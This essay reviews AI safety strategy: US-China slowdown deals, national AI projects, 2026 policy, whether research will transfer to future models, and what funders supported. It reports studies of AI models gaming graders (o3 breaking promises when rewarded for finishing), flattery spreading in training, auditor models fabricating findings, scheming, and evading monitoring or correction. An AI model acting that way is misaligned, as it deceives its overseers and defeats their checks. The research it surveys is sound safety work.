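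### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI, but argues that a common danger doesn't settle which of them ends up more powerful. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

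One critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) thought China might accept equality but never a permanent second place. Mowshowitz conceded that, if so, there may be no deal both sides would sign. But he replied that peace treaties often look impossible until the parties sign them, and that governments did things during Covid that had seemed unthinkable weeks earlier.

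Friedman's objection is the hardest to answer because it is about the research rules themselves. Publishing everything would help safety researchers in every country but also give up part of the American lead. A weaker deal could limit training while keeping the algorithms secret, but outside researchers would know much less about the systems they were trying to make safe.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that people who disagree about how fast AI will progress could postpone the argument. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep to such an agreement, since AI has already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction.

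### Control over chips and over people

The technology writer Ramez Naam called Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism. He accepted that its aims were anti-authoritarian, but thought its restrictions violated at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. He also thought a sudden leap to superintelligence was unlikely, and on that view the restrictions would bring very little benefit.

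Buterin was more sympathetic, though he was unsure how fast AI would progress. He gave the plan credit for requiring openness and for letting any of several powers cut computing capacity worldwide. He considered this much safer than a switch that lets a few powers disable their enemies' computers and keep their own running.

People who otherwise like the plan worry about hidden projects. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the scenario's supplements, which estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof. This 80% confidence interval assumes that the United States enforces the deal competently. Alexander reports that a project with about 1.5% of the world's AI computing power would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly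 improves itself.

A better algorithm could shorten that decade. In the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one commenter asked about a secret project developing a brain-like design. The reply was that discontinuous advances that need far less computing power than frontier AI have been rare. That is reasonable evidence about the past, but a government with only 1% of the world's chips has an unusually strong motive to look for such an advance.

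The plan tries to limit this danger by restraining algorithms while letting computing power grow, because published algorithms reach hidden projects and chips don't. Tom Davidson, another critic, objects that this piles up "dry tinder": if the deal collapsed, governments could turn an enormous stock of chips to AI research at once, and the race would be faster than if nobody had slowed down. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that the danger depends more on how much people know about alignment when the race restarts, and that they would know more by then. Restricting chips would shrink the stockpile but leave more of the progress to algorithms, which are easier to hide.

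One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict the algorithms directly, by letting only researchers with security clearances learn about advances and making it a serious crime to pass them on. Kokotajlo answered that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and developers' safety claims. Another participant pointed out that if both governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly, and the deal would then depend on both being too frightened to try. Such secrecy might delay the spread of dangerous knowledge, but it would also exclude most of the people who could notice a mistake in a safety method.

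### For and against a national project

The best argument for a national project is that private companies cannot keep their models safe from foreign spies. Barnett and Scher expect companies to build advanced AI before they can protect it against a determined state, so rivals will steal the models and the leader will lose its lead. A government could improve security, stop domestic companies from racing each other, and apply the same safeguards to all frontier work in the country.

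A national project's effect on safety depends on its foreign rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the front-runner's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. To use invented numbers, if the top American company leads a domestic competitor by 0.1 and the enmity between them is 0.5, it chooses safety of 0.2. A national project that leads China by 0.3 would choose 0.6 at the same enmity, but only 0.3 at an enmity of 1, which means it thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster. If China then responded with its own project and cut the lead to 0.1, the American project would choose 0.1, half the company's level. Merging companies makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger factor than the enmity.

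The project's purpose could also work against safety. In the version Barnett and Scher describe, the government would keep powerful AI from its adversaries, build superintelligence and use it to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. People running such a project would want systems that obey them and perform well in a conflict. Some alignment research would help them build such systems, but it would also make the systems more useful to anyone who seized control of them.

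Secrecy would affect safety researchers most directly. American law has restricted what experts may publish about military radar since the Second World War, and people who work on nuclear weapons face stricter limits. Under similar rules, researchers in a national AI project could still read everything outsiders had published, but the outsiders could no longer test their methods on the leading model or learn whether a method had failed and why.

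Secrecy makes work published before it begins more valuable, especially if people could apply that work without its inventors' help. It also matters which safety researchers get clearances, because those few would have to judge which outside work still applied. One of the most useful questions an outsider could answer now is Barnett and Scher's question about research that is ready for the project's AI systems to carry out.

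Better security is an advantage of a national project, but the government could help companies protect their models without taking over the companies. Ending domestic competition would help more if the United States were far ahead and China were not racing. If China is close behind, a national project looks worse than firm rules for private companies, since it would raise the stakes of the race with China and leave fewer people able to check the project's safety work.

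### Where governments stood in December 2026

The United States still took a light-touch approach. On September 29, six leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, and that President Trump described it as "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

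Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has voluntarily committed to form a safety team and hire an auditor. Each is also to announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. By the January date, it also aims for an independent board committee to have met to review its compliance. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

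According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the companies settled these dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that adopted its charter in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Putting an intelligence official in charge suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter, but the task force has so far overseen the companies without taking over any of their work.

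Talks with China have produced less. Axios reported in September that the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included it. None of this limits training or lets either country inspect the other's chips.

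The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities and doesn't bind any government. It could still help researchers in rival countries cooperate on safety work before their governments agree on anything else.

A move towards firmer rules would be easy to see. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. A law that set penalties and made auditors publish their findings would give companies a reason to adopt methods they now treat as optional. The first signs of a national project would probably be security clearances for ordinary AI researchers, a sharp fall in what companies publish, and government control over who can train the largest models. A written agreement to declare data centres would be a much stronger sign of a slowdown than another summit statement, because the United States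 and China would have to reveal something that each now has reason to hide.

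## Whether research done now will apply to the first advanced AI

A slowdown would give safety researchers more time, but their results must also apply to the first advanced AI, which may be unlike any model they can study now. However, AI is becoming able to do research, so the researchers may not have to finish the work themselves.

### What has stayed the same since 2017

Nearly all leading models descend from the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, architecture has mostly mattered less than training objectives, data and scale. Until about 2023, developers trained larger and larger models to predict the next word in growing amounts of web text. Then they began to choose the text more carefully, and later they added large amounts of reinforcement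 learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

Reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing power than the initial training on text, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026). Beam, a recent model, was trained on text for just under four weeks using 6,144 chips, then with reinforcement learning for four weeks using about 10,500, which is at least 1.7 times as much chip time. Developers now use around a million different environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring them.

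Model architecture has therefore changed less than training methods have. Safety researchers have reason to care more about training, because it probably does more to shape a model's aims. A typical model in 2022 was trained mostly to imitate human writing, whereas one built in 2026 may have been trained mostly to produce outputs that score highly.

*Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024 what the first human-level AI would look like. Seven expected something close to the language models of the time, with improvements, and four expected something quite different. The sceptics were partly right. Adam Gleave warned that developers might run out of text, and they have since turned to reinforcement learning, which needs less of it. Daniel Filan recalled that people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, which learned to play Go first from human games and then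 through reinforcement learning. Today's models resemble AlphaGo more than GPT-4 did, but developers made these changes by adding to language models rather than replacing them.

Two of the seven interviewees thought that researchers should study language models even if they were unlikely to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist. They compared this to dodging an oncoming truck even though heart disease kills more people. The comparison works only if research can avert the danger from language models, which MIRI doubted. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

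### A more efficient way to learn

Steven Byrnes expects a different kind of system, "brain-like" AI, and works on its safety. Such an AI would use the same learning principles as the human brain. In his account, most of the brain learns from scratch during a person's life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the innate drives that steer this learning. An AI built on these principles would learn mainly by planning and pursuing rewards, without first imitating billions of pages of human text.

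In 2025, Byrnes argued that progress towards such a system depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. He expects that once somebody discovers the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Some critics of AI 2040 agree, and therefore think its limits on large computing clusters would not be enough. One defender of the plan replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale, so small laboratories are unlikely to overtake large ones.

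The human brain shows that more efficient learning is possible, since a child learns to talk from perhaps tens of millions of words, while large models train on trillions. The transformer's history supports both sides. The transformer's inventors trained their best version on eight chips in three and a half days, which shows that a small team can change the whole field. But it took years of enormous spending to get from that model to GPT-4, and rivals had plenty of time to notice.

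If Byrnes is right, experiments on language models will become much less useful, and the danger may also be greater. Models that learn from human writing pick up a detailed understanding of what people value, which developers can build on in later training. A system that learned by trial and error would not start with that understanding.

His scenario is less likely if the first advanced AI arrives soon, because a new method would have to overtake systems that already do much of a top researcher's work. It becomes more likely once that AI exists. In his interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, David Krueger said that researchers abandon many promising designs because the designs need too much tuning, and that AI could do the tuning. So the first advanced AI may well be a familiar kind of system that soon designs an unfamiliar successor. Today's experiments would then help people decide whether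 to trust the first system, and more general theory would matter for its successor.

### What has carried over between models

Descriptions of possible failures have stayed useful longer than measurements of how often they happen. In 2022 and 2023, before there was much to observe, researchers wrote that models might learn to pursue reward for its own sake. By 2026, early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 were speculating about what a grader would probably check and adjusting their answers to match.

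Some methods also work on models other than those they were made for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems devised ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best of these methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, but a new generation of models with different training is a bigger change than an increase in size.

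Monitoring has carried over less well to newer models because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In May 2026, Apollo Research made tests of current models its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*). It now mainly aims to learn how trends in training affect whether future models will scheme.

Good behaviour in current models may not carry over to later ones either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

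### Two studies of reinforcement learning

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a model can change within a single training run. It studied whether reinforcement learning makes models try to please the grader, the automatic process that scores their work, at the expense of what developers want. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards that.

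The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Any difference in behaviour had to come from what the copies had learned about these preferences. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or suspect a test.

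The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

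Anyone who had tested only the earlier version would have badly underestimated how far the later one would follow the grader. The later version also looks very honest if the grader is thought to reward honesty, so a good score on an honesty test is weak evidence that it is honest. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader over users and developers, though the strength of this trend varied between tests.

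The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it during a training course with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Perhaps Olmo's reinforcement learning was too limited or too uniform to produce it. The attempt was also small, and o3 is no longer a leading model, so the effect needs testing on current systems.

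Researchers are now trying to predict these changes. In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They proposed a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and checked it against several training pipelines. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, and found that its estimates closely matched the changes they measured in language models.

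In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common a trait is after one round of selection:

change = covariance of the trait with the score ÷ average score

In an invented example, 20% of a model's answers flatter the grader. Those answers score 0.6 on average and the rest score 0.5, for an overall average of 0.52. The covariance between flattery and score is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.016. If training makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its score, the share of flattering answers rises by 0.016 ÷ 0.52, or about 3 percentage points. After ten such rounds, the share reaches about 61%. Flattery spreads because it comes with slightly higher scores, even though nobody set out to reward it, and Soubki and colleagues call this "hitchhiking".

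Van der Weij and colleagues also predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards. If a model trains for 1,000 rounds in a single environment, a narrow trick can earn a reward 1,000 times. If each round takes place in a different environment, each trick earns a reward only once, while working out what the grader rewards can still succeed every time. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise start out much rarer than other strategies and still become dominant if training is varied enough. If this is right, using a million environments makes reward-seeking more likely.

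This theory is based on today's training methods, but it may still be useful if those methods are replaced. The Price equation applies to any process that makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so it could also apply to a brain-like AI, which would learn from rewards too. However, researchers can use the theory only for traits they already know how to measure, so they can't rely on it to detect new ones.

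### Unfinished theory as instructions for AI

Most foundational theory is much further from use. In April 2025, Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that such work is worth doing even if people would need decades to finish it, because early AIs capable of research could take over any line of work that people had described clearly enough. People could ask the AIs to continue a half-finished agenda instead of relying more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and AI control could plausibly be useful sooner.

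One commenter agreed that some thought was better than none, but guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. Time spent on it can't go to policy or the safety of existing models. A flawed agenda might also lead AI researchers in the wrong direction, and theorists have an obvious motive to believe that their work will matter.

Under the invented figures from the start, theory had a 10% chance of being ready in time for a hurried builder. If AI assistance made that a certainty, the value of theory in that scenario would rise from 0.0036 to 0.036, which only equals the value of empirical work. The theory would still have to fit the system, and the builder would still have to use it. Nesov's argument also concerns only the part of this gain that depends on notes people write now, and AI would speed up empirical work too.

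Chen and colleagues tested something close to Nesov's idea. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise ways of reducing the ten kinds of bad behaviour, and found that the best AI methods did better than the researchers' methods. Starting the AI systems from the humans' ideas didn't improve their results. This counts against the value of human hints where public benchmarks measure success. It is weaker evidence about agent foundations, where no benchmark exists and the hints would come from years of work.

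The objection that researchers' time would be better spent on other work applies most strongly to a theorist who plans to spend years on a proof that AI could soon produce in days. It applies less to spending a few months writing down what a solution would have to do and why earlier attempts failed. Those notes would help people check an AI's answer even if the AI could have found it without them.

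### A pause before the handoff

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap is the most detailed plan for using AI in this way. It is written for Plan C, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead. The company prepares until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive. It then keeps improving its models under strict safeguards, while those models do more and more of the safety research.

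The company pauses when its models are capable enough to automate both AI research and safety research, whether or not it can trust them yet. It spends most of its lead making them trustworthy and improving their safety work. Then it hands the work over to them, keeping some of the lead so that they don't have to rush.

Pausing later would give the company more capable AI assistants for the same number of months. But beyond this point, people would struggle to follow the research, and smarter AI would have to wait for them to catch up. The company should pause earlier if its safeguards are failing or if it has an unusually large lead.

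For the handoff to go well, each generation of AI has to make the next at least as well aligned, wise and competent as itself. Supporters think a large number of ordinary, well-run experiments could make the first such system trustworthy enough without a deep theory of agency. But many of those experiments need models that don't exist yet, and the methods could all fail for the same reason.

The plan also depends on what AI is good at. If making a successor safe takes conceptual research that nobody can easily check, and AI is comparatively bad at this, the company will have to make its models far more powerful in general before they are competent to take over. By then they could be advancing AI capabilities very quickly. The roadmap expects real companies to do worse than the plan anyway, by pushing capabilities too far and losing control without ever deciding to hand it over.

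### What AI researchers can already do

AI already does a good deal of research. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) reported in September that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. He also noted that an unreleased OpenAI model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a machine-verified proof.

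The French mathematician Jean Leray made the first major progress on that problem in 1934, and nobody had settled it since. A theorist who can state a problem exactly should no longer assume that solving it will take decades.

AI can also choose its own approach to a problem. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each AI researcher searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and kept trying to improve the benchmark scores. This is good evidence that AI can do more than carry out other people's plans. But the benchmarks showed whether each method had worked, and some of the most important safety questions have no such measure. Chen and colleagues chose a task with benchmarks partly because an AI researcher's mistakes are more dangerous where only fallible human judgement can catch them.

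### Proofs and definitions

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute published an exact statement of the Navier–Stokes problem and offered $1 million for a solution. If an AI writes a proof and a program checks it, anyone who trusts the program can accept the result without understanding the proof, as long as the formal statement matches the original problem.

In safety research, deciding what to prove is much of the problem. Suppose people want proof that an AI will accept correction, which they define as never preventing its operators from pressing an off switch. The AI could meet this definition and still persuade them never to press the switch, or build a successor that doesn't have one. The operators would then be in danger even if a computer had confirmed every line of the proof.

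Computer science faced a similar difficulty in the 1930s, when Alonzo Church proposed a precise definition of what can be calculated by following rules. Mathematicians proved it equivalent to another definition, but Kurt Gödel remained unconvinced. Alan Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating persuaded him. Today's AI could probably have found the equivalence proofs quickly, but no program could have certified Turing's argument that he had captured the right idea, because it was not a theorem.

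AI could still help with definitions by proposing hundreds of them and searching for loopholes like the missing switch. People can often see that a loophole is bad once somebody points it out. The remaining danger is a flaw that people don't recognise, or one that a misaligned AI finds and doesn't report.

Imperfect measures have already caused problems in automated safety research. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI systems to investigate other models. When they rewarded findings that looked concerning, the auditor learned to make up alarming ones. It learned to state conclusions it had not established when they rewarded it for identifying a behaviour they had planted. They got much better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models with no planted behaviour. A small model trained this way matched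 a much larger one. They could fix the problem because they knew what they had planted, but nobody has a known answer to check against for what it means for an AI to be aligned.

### Who directs the work

Whoever owns the computers can decide what AI researchers work on. One commenter on Nesov's essay concluded that theorists should make their case to the heads of AI companies now, because otherwise their agendas probably won't be pursued. Another thought company leaders would hardly matter, because several companies have similar models and at least one will probably sell access, which would let outside researchers pursue whatever they like.

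Outsiders largely have access to frontier models today, but they may lose it when it matters most. Companies may keep models to themselves once the models are very useful for hacking or starting rival businesses, and Anthropic has already paused general releases of new frontier models. Companies may also use most of their computing power for their own research. If AI is improving very fast, outsiders could be far behind even if the models they can use are only three months old.

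Using AI for safety research may not help a builder finish that research in time. Suppose a safety theory needs 20 years of work at today's pace and a dangerous system needs four. If AI speeds up both tenfold, the theory takes two years and the system about five months, so the theory still comes far too late. It would be ready in time only if the builder gave it a much larger share of AI labour than capability research, or paused capability research until the AI finished the theory. A company with a two-week lead will probably do neither, even if its AI is very good at mathematics.

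## What funders have paid for and the reasons they gave

AI companies can assign AI systems to research any problem they like, but many human safety researchers work on what funders will pay for. When funders publish their reasons, they show what they believed when they chose what to fund, sometimes including what kind of AI they expected and who they thought would build it.

Daniel Dewey left one of the most explicit records of a funder's reasoning in 2017, when he was considering how much support agent foundations research deserved. He led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for the research. Dewey found them unpersuasive and relied instead on the simple argument that designers need to understand what they are building.

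### How Dewey reached 10%

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no one who had predicted, explained or fixed a problem in a real AI system by using a complete set of axioms for reasoning. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI, an idealised agent based on Solomonoff's learner, inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He also thought that any computationally feasible approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

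A large part of that 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the systems of 2017. If advanced AI came soon, it would probably resemble existing machine learning, and the theory would be especially unlikely to apply. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory has a 45% chance of applying to an unfamiliar kind of AI and a 5% chance of applying to a familiar one. If the two kinds are equally likely, the overall chance is 25%. Someone who becomes 80% confident that advanced AI will be the familiar kind should lower the overall chance to 13%, even if their opinion of the theory hasn't changed.

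Dewey also noticed that few AI researchers supported the work. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed MIRI's papers, and their reviews suggested that the research could do little to reduce risk compared with other technical work. MIRI's isolation from academia might explain some of this, but Dewey doubted that it explained it all, because other topics MIRI had proposed, such as making AI accept correction, had attracted academics. Given these doubts, he put the chance that a mature theory would significantly help at 20%, assuming that researchers did relatively little other alignment work.

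Dewey halved his estimate from 20% to 10% because other work might leave the theory with little to add. He was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially Paul Christiano's idea of training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. His 10% is higher than the 5% that comes from multiplying 20% by the remaining 25%. He did not present his estimate as a multiplication, and his respect for MIRI's researchers raised the lowest figure he would consider.

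One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that it was concrete enough to write code for, which made it easier to criticise, and that many of its problems would eventually arise for MIRI too. Dewey was right that methods based on human examples and feedback would suit the systems companies built next. But he expected safety to come from humans endorsing each step of an AI's reasoning, whereas developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning that rewards results.

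### From a credence to a grant

A 10% chance of significant help could justify a lot of money, so Dewey also had to weigh other considerations. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its dangers. Agent foundations research did little to increase that number because few AI researchers were interested in it. But other funders were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could expand if it had more money, whereas most safety grants also took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

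A funder may support a neglected group that will probably fail, and give nothing to a more promising line of research because nobody is ready to work on it. These considerations have little to do with who builds the first advanced AI.

A few months later, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, after a grant of $500,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributes the increase largely to an outstanding machine-learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance.

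The funding therefore rose sharply without any stated change in what Open Philanthropy expected advanced AI to look like. Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, but these grants were also for general support, and by then MIRI had shifted its main effort to research that involved much more engineering. Using the totals to measure the funder's confidence in agent foundations would greatly overestimate it.

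### $30 million and a seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended its largest AI safety grant of the year, $30 million over three years, for OpenAI, then a nonprofit and a possible builder of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee its safety and governance work. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership between the two organizations.

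Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would in that case probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and expected a close relationship with OpenAI to be more useful than any particular line of research. In terms of the product introduced earlier, it was paying to raise the chance that a builder would use safety methods, whatever those methods turned out to be.

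In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI with Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that one board member's influence is difficult to prove. The commenter was virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the money, and thought it would probably have raised its next round sooner.

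Another participant compared research on new kinds of models to drawing balls from an urn, at $1 million a draw with a 1% chance of a winner. On those numbers, a company that could already afford 100 draws would raise its chance of at least one success from 63% to 73% with another $30 million. The first commenter rejected the analogy because they had seen investors on another AI company's board pay for smaller milestones along the way. Even so, a grant meant to make a builder safer can also help it build faster. In August 2026, Richard Ngo argued more broadly in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers had helped the three leading companies push towards advanced AI "under the banner of safety".

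The published reasons may also be incomplete. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Personal trust may have made the partnership look more promising than it would have to a stranger, though this doesn't show that the stated reasons were false. Dewey's doubts about agent foundations also relied heavily on Christiano's ideas, so the judgements about agent foundations and the OpenAI partnership were not independent.

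Some readers suspected other motives at the time. One commenter on Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) said they would be pleased to learn that the money was really for a good safety programme that OpenAI's internal politics made hard to fund, but that the published explanation would then be "a gross misrepresentation".

### A grant for a lull or a moratorium

Few funders have specified the circumstances in which theory would be useful. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, did so in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). He gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that supports speculative basic research, through Manifund, a platform that lets individuals direct grants. Kidd conceded that some of this research had a low chance of being useful, but thought it might be critical if AI arrived later or improved much more abruptly than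 he expected, or if early AI systems were no help with alignment.

In the discussion, Kidd named two situations in which agent foundations would be most useful. In the first, a long lull in AI progress gives theorists time to design a reliable agent. In the second, developers build AI systems aligned well enough to do research, and a moratorium holds back superintelligence while those systems work on aligning it, possibly starting from existing theory. Human experts in the theory could then check the systems' work.

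A commenter answered that a moratorium would provide the time for slow research, so researchers should wait until they know they have that time. The commenter also expected companies to use easier methods that depend on gradual progress, even if a good theory existed. The commenter was most persuaded by the argument about checking the work of AI systems. That argument is also the best reason not to wait, because people can't quickly become experts in a difficult theory and a moratorium might be short. But it justifies maintaining a group of experts more clearly than it justifies a large expansion.

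### Funding in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, nearly all of which involved experiments on language models. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new ways of aligning superintelligence. It assumed steady progress and focused mainly on agents based on language models.

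Open Philanthropy expected many current methods to fail on systems far more capable than people, and it wanted theoretical work that would give a more principled account of how AI behaves. But the theory it had in mind mostly starts from the neural networks companies already build. One of its favourite topics, for example, was using a model's internal structure to estimate the chance of behaviour too rare to appear in tests. Its two stated motivations concern what AI systems might do, and barely address whether a hurried company would adopt the results.

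In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with governments, companies and charities. It deliberately chose research areas it thought the safety community underrated, and listed its research questions roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. It thinks today's methods will probably be insufficient for future systems, and two of its advisers praised the search for provable guarantees.

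UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the 60 projects funded from more than 800 applications. Economists from Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and control over an AI's memory could shape its behaviour. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training algorithm with more predictable results. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI that explains and checks hypotheses with as little agency as possible. The Stanford and LawZero projects would help most if the builder of the first advanced AI were willing to change how it trains or designs its models.

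OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the fund. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argued that frontier developers are best placed to do research that needs their models and a lot of computing power. The company wanted independent researchers to explore conceptual ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped scaling. OpenAI, a likely builder of the first advanced AI, is therefore paying outsiders to prepare for the failure of its own approach, though it did not commit to using what they find.

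Other company-backed funding goes to work closer to existing products. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced 11 grants from its AI Safety Fund in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund had asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. One grant paid Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming without looking inside the model.

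The largest of these programmes is Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. It develops mathematical ways to verify that an AI system will behave safely. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the programme at £59 million.

| Programme | Money | Place of theory | Builder the programme seems to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40m | Mostly about neural networks; high bar for the rest | A company building language-model agents |
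| Alignment Project | £27m (about $36m) | Prominent, alongside experiments | A developer that needs new methods and might change its designs |
| AI Safety Fund's 11 grants | Over $5m | Not among the requested topics | A company with models much like today's |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m (about $79m) | Large, but aimed at verifying particular systems | At first, developers who accept mathematical checks before deployment |

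The last column is an inference from what each funder chose to support. The announcements don't give an exact share for theory, partly because a project on the mathematics of neural networks could count as either theory or empirical work.

### Who is available to fund

Arb Research's 2025 survey offers another way to compare the areas. Its staff estimates are rough, and one person may appear in several rows.

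| Research agenda | Full-time staff | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Attacking current models to find failures | Over 100 | 57 |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Proofs that a safety process works with enough resources | 5–10 | 4 |
| Mathematical theory of learning agents | 3 | 6 |
| Agents that modify themselves safely | 1–10 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | No estimate | 10 |

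The survey gives estimates for eight theory agendas, which total 14 to 73 people, fewer than the low estimate for reverse-engineering alone. The numbers may be small because funders doubt theory or because few people can do it. These causes may also reinforce each other, since a field with few jobs attracts few students and then produces few good applications.

What funders know also affects what they fund. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that its 21 research areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and were not a list of the most important ones. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, now tries to influence what researchers propose. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, trainees at Coefficient Giving may talk to potential grantees about important neglected work and help draft a future call for proposals.

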